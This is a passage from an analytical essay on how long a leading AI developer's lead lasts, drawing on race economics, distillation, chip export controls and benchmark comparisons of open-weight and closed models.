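Current disclosure rules do little to help a competitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes public knowledge of internally used systems as limited. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies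 what developers must make public about models used internally. They want more disclosure but suggest giving the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders, partly because a public report could reveal a new training run to competitors well before the model's release.

Some outsiders already see more of the race than the competitors do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). An evaluator in that position could know that a window had closed while the leader still thought it was open.

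Keeping a success secret for years is harder. The participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* also mentioned forces that expose capabilities, including the need to earn money from models, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. A delay of months seems more likely than permanent silence, and a leader can allow for that by ignoring rivals' silence over the last several months.

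### Choi's model of an unknown hazard rate

Rivals may not know how hard the problem is, and their rate can change when they find out. Jay Choi brought this uncertainty into the economics of research races in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991). In his model, firms must complete an intermediate stage before they can finish the project, and they do not know that stage's hazard rate. When one firm completes the stage, the other is behind, which lowers its chance of winning. But the other firm also learns that the stage may be easier than it feared, which shortens the time it can expect to need.

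Earlier models included only the bad news for the follower, which is that it has fallen behind. In one of them, the follower dropped out as soon as the leader was slightly ahead, because it had no hope of winning. Hussain explains that the good news, which is that the goal is reachable, can reverse this result and make the follower speed up. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the follower doubted beforehand that the goal was reachable. A firm that was already sure learns little from a rival's success and is simply further behind.

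An example shows how large the good news can be. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a problem is solvable, and that if it is, the firm's hazard rate is 1 a year. The firm works for a year and fails. By the same reasoning as with the 100 leaders, it should lower its estimate of that chance to 27 percent. Then it hears that a rival has succeeded, so it should raise the estimate to 100 percent. This almost quadruples its estimate of its hazard rate, even though the rival has told it nothing about the method.

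The news can also change how hard the firm works. In Hussain's model, a firm's research effort is proportional to the probability it gives to success being possible. A firm that gives 25 percent makes a quarter of the effort it would make if it were certain. If a follower behaved the same way, proof that the goal was reachable would make it work four times as hard. Without such proof, firms grow more pessimistic over time. *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) finds that they invest less as this happens and may leave the race. A leader that keeps its success secret may therefore face a falling hazard rate, and announcing the success could push the rate back up.

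Choi's result depends on each firm learning of the other's success automatically. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) lets firms hide a success. Its formulas apply to the firm in the last example if that firm has one rival with the same hazard rate. If the rival would announce a success at once, its silence over the year counts as a second failure, and the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 12 percent, instead of the 27 percent in that example. If the rival would conceal a success and go straight on to the second stage, which also has a hazard rate of 1 a year, its silence shows only that it has not finished both stages. That removes most of the information in the silence, and the chance falls only to 21 percent.

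The first rival's success closes the leader's window and is also evidence that the problem is easier than it had seemed. In the gamma example, suppose all the rivals share the same constant rate and the first succeeds after exactly a year. That success raises the estimated rate of the three remaining rivals by half from what it was after a year without a success. The median wait for one of those three to succeed falls from about 20 months to 12 and a half.

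## What lets rivals catch up sooner, and what holds them back

A rival's hazard rate depends on how much of the leader's work it can reuse rather than repeat. Knowledge reaches rivals through publications, staff moves, products and even just the news that something works, a process economists call spillover.

### News that something works

In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins by a wide margin. For months afterward, outsiders knew roughly which kinds of components it combined, but not its exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, recounts how a small academic team still came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's system, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3 percent on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2 percent for AlphaFold 2,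 and may have needed only half as much computation to train. The team published its work the same day DeepMind released its full method, so it had not copied the details.

Reasoning models spread even faster. Several labs followed OpenAI's o1 within months, some using much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. Epoch also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If true, this would fit Choi's point that rivals learn from one firm's success that the goal may be easier to reach than they feared.

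How much time a rival can save in this way depends on whether money can speed up the rest of the work. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, say a research problem has a larger "surface area" the more people can usefully work on it at once. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear weapons and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the engineers should build. By 1942 physicists had divided the job into parts that separate teams could work on in parallel, such as enriching uranium and shaping the explosives.

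Levin and Maas call this later stage the runway. A government that recognizes the runway can start a crash program like the Manhattan Project or Apollo, each of which cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP at its peak. They have in mind a program that would shorten the wait for AGI from more than ten years to roughly three and a half to eight. A leader's success would be strong evidence to other governments that the runway exists.

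They also consider that there may be no runway, because the last step is a single insight that costs almost nothing to apply. Money would then barely help a rival find it, but once the insight leaked, any rival with enough chips could use it almost at once. Governments can also misjudge how far along the technology is. The US defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on an ambitious AI program from 1983 to 1993, which was far too early.

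Levin and Maas's picture of AI funding is out of date. In 2020, when they imagined a crash program with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, no AI lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding. Epoch AI now describes the American data center buildout as larger than the Manhattan Project and Apollo at their peaks. A government would struggle to multiply that by ten, but it could more easily multiply the resources of a company that is short of chips. A crash program today would therefore probably help a follower more than the leader.

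### Publication, gossip and staff moves

Publication gives rivals the method itself, but they can take a while to use it. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the Allen Institute for AI, describes one case in his newsletter, Interconnects. In late 2024, researchers introduced Gated DeltaNet, which lets a model handle long texts with less computation. By mid-2026, Moonshot had used a related method in Kimi K3, and Alibaba had switched its Qwen models to a similar design.

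AI may be making it easier to infer what a publication leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet shipped them to users.

People who change jobs take their companies' unpublished knowledge with them, presumably including which experiments failed. Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French company with much less compute. Others move from universities to the richest labs, which pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American figure is still about twice as high when adjusted for purchasing power. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

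American and Chinese companies also learn from each other's products. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that the American startup Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its model Inkling. Cursor, an American company that makes coding software, built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

Spillover helps followers less than it might seem, because leaders benefit from it too. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms working on similar technology spend 10 percent more on research. Market value is a poor measure of how fast a firm progresses, but the estimate doesn't suggest that copying could make up for having a tenth of the compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training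 runs. They would have little reason to do so if they could learn what works from others.

### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation gives a rival some of a capability without knowing how the leader produced it, and the rival may need only a small set of the stronger model's answers. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

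DeepSeek ran a larger test with R1 as the teacher, training several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. AIME and MATH contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
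|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Even the largest student has far fewer parameters in total. The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it did only somewhat better than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

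The compute that distillation saves varies just as much with the test. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the pretraining compute (pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training) needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. It estimates a several-fold saving across a broad range of abilities, but calls the evidence for this patchy. For instance, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method.

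Distilled models also tend to do worse on questions that require broad knowledge. To reason well in many settings, a model usually has to learn from its own large-scale trial and error, which the follower still has to pay for.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with over 13 million from MiniMax, 3.4 million from Moonshot and 150,000 from DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that a rival can start copying a public model almost as soon as it is released.

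If an exchange were 10,000 tokens long, as Lambert has suggested, MiniMax would have collected about 130 billion tokens and Moonshot 34 billion. DeepSeek would have collected only 1.5 billion. That is less than half of what it used to distill R1, and probably too little to explain much of its progress. The accusations have grown since February. In September Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* describes a larger case. US agencies accused six Chinese companies on September 8. But as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out, these disclosures do not measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI.

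Lambert argued in July that copying other models had contributed little to Kimi K3, at most "to a relatively small degree". He thinks the model is too good for copying to explain it, and that Moonshot's engineers are solving many of the same problems as engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from K3's uneven results. K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks but was far behind them in hacking and mathematics, as one might expect if it had learned selected skills from another model. This is weak evidence, though, because Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking and mathematics.

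Later reporting counts somewhat against Lambert. American companies have made their models harder to distill, and a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that these safeguards had slowed its work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead. It probably would not have looked for substitutes if it gained almost nothing from distillation. Stan (2026) writes in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result.

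A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation very likely saves time, but nobody outside these companies can say whether it saves weeks or many months.

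### Stolen files

A rival that steals a model's trained parameters gets its capabilities without training its own model, so the window closes that day. If the leader doesn't notice the theft, it will go on planning as if no rival had caught up.

A rival that steals a model still needs enough chips to run it. The rival also lacks the training data, code and experience used to build it, so it may fall behind again as soon as the leader makes its next advance. The theft of a model that can do AI research would be more serious, because the rival could use it to develop a successor.

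### Falling costs

Even a rival that learns nothing from the leader can eventually afford to match what the leader has today, because chips get cheaper and better algorithms get more out of each chip. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of these gains. The access effect is that more developers can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, can train a better model for the same money.

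Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and efficiency triples every year. After two years, a company with $111 million can train an equally good one. If the original developer spends $1 billion again at that point, it can train a model that would have cost $9 billion at the start. The access effect lets rivals match the leader's old model, while the performance effect gives the leader a chance to get ahead again with a better one.

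*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better algorithms alone halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or a 2.8-fold reduction each year. Moonshot reports a similar gain for Kimi K3. It says changes to the design, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, released a year earlier.

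Models also become cheaper to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. People who could never pay for a training run can therefore use such models, provided somebody else trains and releases them.

With these rates, we can convert a shortage of compute into a delay. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to reach the leader's present level. If the compute required halves every eight months, that takes about 27 months. If distillation also cuts the requirement by a factor of four, the rival needs only a further 2.5-fold gain, which takes about 11 months. If its compute doubles every year as well, the wait falls to about six months.

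Ho and colleagues give a range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the 27 months could be as few as 17 or as many as 47. The calculation also assumes that efficiency gains reach everyone, including the rival. Even so, it helps explain how a developer with far fewer chips can be only months behind. Even if the leader keeps its tenfold advantage in compute, its lead in months is shorter when the whole field improves faster.

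### Compute, export controls and waiting

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. A developer with less compute can test fewer ideas, and it may also gain less from the ones that work. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so developers with the most compute benefit most from it.

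Training adds a further delay. Epoch AI assumes a new run takes about three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. A rival can skip this wait if it can add the method to a model it already has, which would explain how Anthropic could have added reasoning in two weeks, as rumored.

US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China to keep the compute gap wide. Chinese developers have partly avoided the controls by renting American chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required suppliers to get a license before shipping American chips to a foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

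Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. These predictions come from anonymous sources, and the rule is only weeks old. Progress also might not slow in proportion to the longer interval, since each model could bring a larger improvement. Constantin reports that both companies are looking for ways around the shortage. Moonshot is seeking capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Z.ai has partly switched on a data center with Chinese chips.

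People disagree about whether distillation undermines the controls. Anthropic, which supports the controls, argues that they limit copying too, because large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because an American model has to answer a hard question only once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes. Both can be right, since a developer needs chips to train on the answers, but fewer than it would need to discover them itself.

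A leader can also lengthen its window by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers, so that rivals cannot query the model to distill it. But former employees can still use what they know, and the leader gives up revenue that could have paid for more compute.

### Whether copying can close a tenfold gap

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference. It argued that an advantage narrows the gap only if it helps poorer labs more than richer ones. Developing new ideas doesn't, because rich labs have at least as much talent and can run more experiments. Published ideas and staff moves help both sides. Distillation does favor the follower, but only severalfold, which is not enough to offset a tenfold difference in compute. Epoch AI therefore thought it unlikely that the gap between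 American and Chinese models would narrow much over the next two or three years, though it did not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough.

Kimi K3 appeared three months later. Lambert ranked it third among the leading developers' models, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and judged that the gap to the American frontier had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. He placed it above Google's and Meta's models, although its developer has a tiny fraction of their money. This shows that having plenty of compute is not enough to put a developer at the frontier.

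K3 is less of a counterexample than the ranking suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American government institutes for evaluating AI, found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. CAISI, the American institute, had also placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the American frontier that spring, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

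Moonshot may not have faced a tenfold gap when it trained K3. Epoch AI's comparison was with MiniMax and Zhipu, and it covered all spending on compute. Moonshot had rented chips abroad. Lambert also says Chinese labs have had fewer customers to serve, so they can devote a larger share of their chips to training. He thinks catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier. If so, a rival could match the leader's current model for much less than the leader spent on it and still be unable to afford to build the next one.

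Epoch AI's conclusion still holds in a narrow form, because no developer short of compute has overtaken the leaders by copying them. But a rival can catch up on a particular capability without overtaking anyone. If Moonshot actually loses its overseas supply under the new chip rule, that could be a better test of how much compute matters. But American companies tightened their safeguards against distillation at around the same time, so if Kimi K4 is late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay each change caused.

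## How far apart AI developers have been

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 lagged behind the leading American models ranged from about five weeks to more than five months, although they all came from the same basic method. An analyst scores the follower's model on a set of tests, then finds the date when a leading model first reached that score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 2026, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no one had released a better open-weight model. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. Studies that measure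 the lag only on release days therefore record it at its smallest.

### The leading companies and everyone else

The leading American companies are much closer to one another than to the developers of open-weight models. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Epoch AI scores them at 155.3 and 155.9 on its Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. These differences are well within the index's margin of error. Meta reached about the same level in April with Muse Spark.

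Google then fell behind. In October it was the closest it had been to the frontier since February, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Its Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than two months old.

Judging by release dates, a leading company's window for general ability has sometimes closed within weeks, when another American company released a model as good. Most published figures for the lag concern open-weight models, so they measure how long a capability takes to spread beyond rival companies to a model anyone can download.

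### Epoch AI's index

In an October 2025 study, Epoch AI measured how many months the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models at each score since January 2023. The average lag was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Individual lags varied far more widely. Open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for several weeks.

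In May 2026, Epoch AI measured the lag differently. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found when the frontier had last been no better. The lag averaged four months. Because the methods differed and the earlier study's interval already included four months, the two studies don't show that the lag was growing.

The estimated lag depends on what counts as "no better". Scores are noisy, so Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these samples. An open model can meet this standard even if it is probably somewhat worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

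Epoch AI also put the average gap at 8 points. According to scaling01, OpenAI's models were improving by 14.3 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take almost seven months, not four. Most of the difference comes from the generous rule for matching, which shortens the lag in months but doesn't affect the gap in points.

The rest probably comes from the uneven pace of progress, which means that the same number of points can represent very different amounts of time. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, while Anthropic gained 8 points in about ten weeks between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.2. *The Epoch Brief* reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

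The size of a point also changes, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as new results arrive. In October 2025 it described 7 points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its scores from May 2026 put the same two models 2.7 points apart.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That average is longer than the open-weight lag, probably in part because the best open models of 2023 and early 2024 mostly came from Meta, while Chinese developers were further behind. In July 2026, scaling01 fitted trend lines to each country's best models and got a similar lag of 6.1 months.

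### Different tests, different lags

Estimates of Kimi K3's lag differed by a factor of more than three depending on the tests used. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, but scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the latter index, and K3 is good at both. It was much weaker at the research-level mathematics in Epoch AI's FrontierMath test, where it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

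Moonshot's own choice of tests made K3 look even better. Moonshot published 35 results, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. Of the 35 results, 24 were for vision or agent work, and none were for hacking, biology or long documents.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that K3 had overturned the common view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Most general measurements do put K3 less than six months behind, but the title of his report, "China has caught up in frontier AI", overstates what they show.

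The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on whether the test questions are public. Across 17 benchmarks, open models matched the scores of closed ones 8 to 10 months later on private tests, but only 4 to 6 months later on public ones. These figures come from about 110 cases in which a closed model was the first to pass a given score and an open model later passed it too. The most likely explanation is that developers of open models train on public test questions or close imitations of them.

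Part of the difference may be an artifact of testing. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often avoid a Chinese developer's own servers. They use the model through other companies, which sometimes run it slightly badly. Some of the supposedly private questions have also leaked.

CAISI saw the same pattern with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The tests DeepSeek had chosen suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months, using tests it had chosen before seeing the results.

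CAISI scores models in much the same way as examiners score students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Epoch AI's index works similarly, but treats each benchmark as a single question and also estimates how well each one separates strong models from weak ones. On CAISI's scale, a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's. A gap this large can sound small when described as "eight months behind".

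CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model when Z.ai released it on June 16. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. The table compares GLM-5.2's scores, in percent, with those of two stronger American models.

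| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 98 | 96 | 99 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 75 | 87 | 81 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 42 | 61 | 78 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39 | 48 | 71 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21 | 38 | 41 |

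All three models score close to the maximum on the tests in the first two rows, so a better model has little room to stand out. From those rows alone, GLM-5.2 would appear to have caught up with Opus 4.8, which had come out less than three weeks earlier. GLM-5.2 is far behind on PortBench, the only private test in the table, but it is also far behind on the two hacking tests, which are public. Secrecy therefore can't fully explain why the gap is larger on these tests, and their difficulty matters too.

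Z.ai rated its GLM-5.2 model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Hacking

Hacking is the best-studied single skill, because governments want to know how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as the best closed models. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

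The shorter figure comes from 70 small tasks. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do some of them, while others need an expert with ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The longer figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking in its time. DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on this test, which is outside the headline range.

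AISI gives the simulated attack less weight because it has few such tests. A model can also get stuck for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of hacking, such as losing track of a long plan. AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Kimi K3 arrived a month after GLM-5.2 and got further in the same attack, reaching step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. But when UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 flaws to exploit, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the flaws.

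Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then became the best open-weight model at hacking. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) put it about five months behind Claude Mythos Preview on the narrower task of building a complete exploit by itself. Barry's tests differ from AISI's, so the higher number doesn't prove that the lag had grown since July, but it does make it harder to argue that the lag was still falling.

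### Whether catch-up time halves with each era

Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim about the trend. They divide the history of language models into three eras, measure how long an open model took to overtake an early closed one in each, and conclude that this time has halved with each new era. They call the trend "remarkably consistent".

They date the start of the early scaling era's race to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI opened to developers in March 2023. Llama 3.1 405B overtook it about 17 months later. The table also shows how often the leading companies released new models in each era.

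| Era | Closed model | Open model that overtook it | Catch-up time | Average time between frontier releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | about 17 months | 213 days |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months | 120 days |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months | 51 days |

Three catch-up times are weak evidence of a trend, because three random values would be in descending order one time in six.

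These three figures also depend on the choice of models, which the paper describes as subjective. In the agentic era, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the paper's own tests, and open models took six months to overtake GPT-5.2. If the paper had started from GPT-5.2, the time would have fallen by less than a third since the reasoning era.

The middle number is the most doubtful. Cloutier and colleagues found that the original DeepSeek-R1 fell short of o1-preview, so they counted DeepSeek as having caught up only when it released an improved version in May 2025. Raschka found that the original R1 had already reached o1-preview's level in January, after 130 days. With his figure, the three times are about 17, 4.3 and 4.8 months, so nearly all of the decline happened before 2025.

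The 17 months may also be too long. Epoch AI judged that DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024, but Cloutier and colleagues don't have any open model overtaking GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, until July 2024.

SemiAnalysis also used different tests for each era. This was reasonable, because the grade-school arithmetic that challenged models in 2023 is no use for comparing the models of 2026. But catching up may be easier on some tests than on others, so the change in tests could explain some of the apparent trend. SemiAnalysis ran most of the tests itself and took care to run the open models as people would have at the time. It sells subscriptions and financial models of the AI industry, so it has some reason to prefer a striking trend to an unclear one.

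Even if all three numbers are right, the followers may not have gained much ground, because the leaders have also been releasing models faster. Dividing each catch-up time by the average time between frontier releases puts open models about 2.4 releases behind in the early scaling era, 2.2 in the reasoning era and 2.9 in the agentic era. Each release may be a smaller step than it used to be, but catch-up times could also have halved because the whole field sped up.

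### Shrinking, stable or cyclical

In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking blog post, fitted a straight line to the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been falling since the summer of 2024, and the line reached zero around December 3, 2026. By coincidence, Raschka measured the lag on that day, using a related Artificial Analysis index, and found it was still 93 days.

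Raschka's own series is useful because it puts several years of releases on one scale. The lag on release day was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had a lag of 175 days when it came out on December 1. These are selected releases, but the lag does not decline steadily across them.

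The 17 benchmarks show the opposite trend from Doubleword's line. On both the private and public ones, the lag was smallest around R1's release in January 2025 and had since grown. AISI's hacking results are the best evidence that the lag has shrunk more recently, though they cover only one skill and two periods.

The cycle that Cloutier and colleagues describe, in which others copy each jump, fits these results better than a steady trend in either direction. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observed that every four to six months a new open model prompts claims that the gap has never been smaller. These claims come just after a release, when the lag is shortest.

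Open models seem to catch up faster than they did with GPT-4, which took them 14 months to match. Since late 2024, most measurements of the lag have been between two and ten months. The low figures come from public tests on release days and the high ones from private tests. There is no good evidence that the typical lag has changed much within that range.

### Why the average is a poor forecast

An average lag of four months may understate how long a new capability will stay exclusive, because such averages usually leave out capabilities that no follower has matched yet. Epoch AI's 2025 study could only compare scores that both open and closed models had reached, and the data from the 17 benchmarks include a lead only once an open model has ended it. The longest leads are the most likely to be missing because they are the most likely to be ongoing at the time of the study.

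Lags measured between public releases also miss any time the leader held its model back. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too short.

Average lags are least accurate when a new model is a large advance. GPT-4 was far ahead of earlier models, and the 14-month lag behind it was four times Epoch AI's average for the same period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a modest advance, and Llama 3.1 405B matched it in about a month. AISI warns for the same reason that its estimate of 4 to 7 months may not apply to the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

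When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the best open-weight model had just reached the level of Fable 5.1, which put it about two months behind. But Fable 5.2 was 8 points above Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, and scaling01 had estimated that Moonshot was improving by 13.8 points a year. At that pace, Moonshot would need about seven months to match Fable 5.2. It could speed up, though, and another American company could match Fable 5.2 much sooner.

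## Claude Mythos Preview: a window from start to end

Outsiders can follow one recent window almost from start to finish. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Several people predicted how long others would take to match it. Less than five months after the announcement, a Chinese company published a model that came close.

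### A head start for defenders

Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the ability came from the same general improvements that every other leading lab was pursuing, so rivals could develop it without aiming to.

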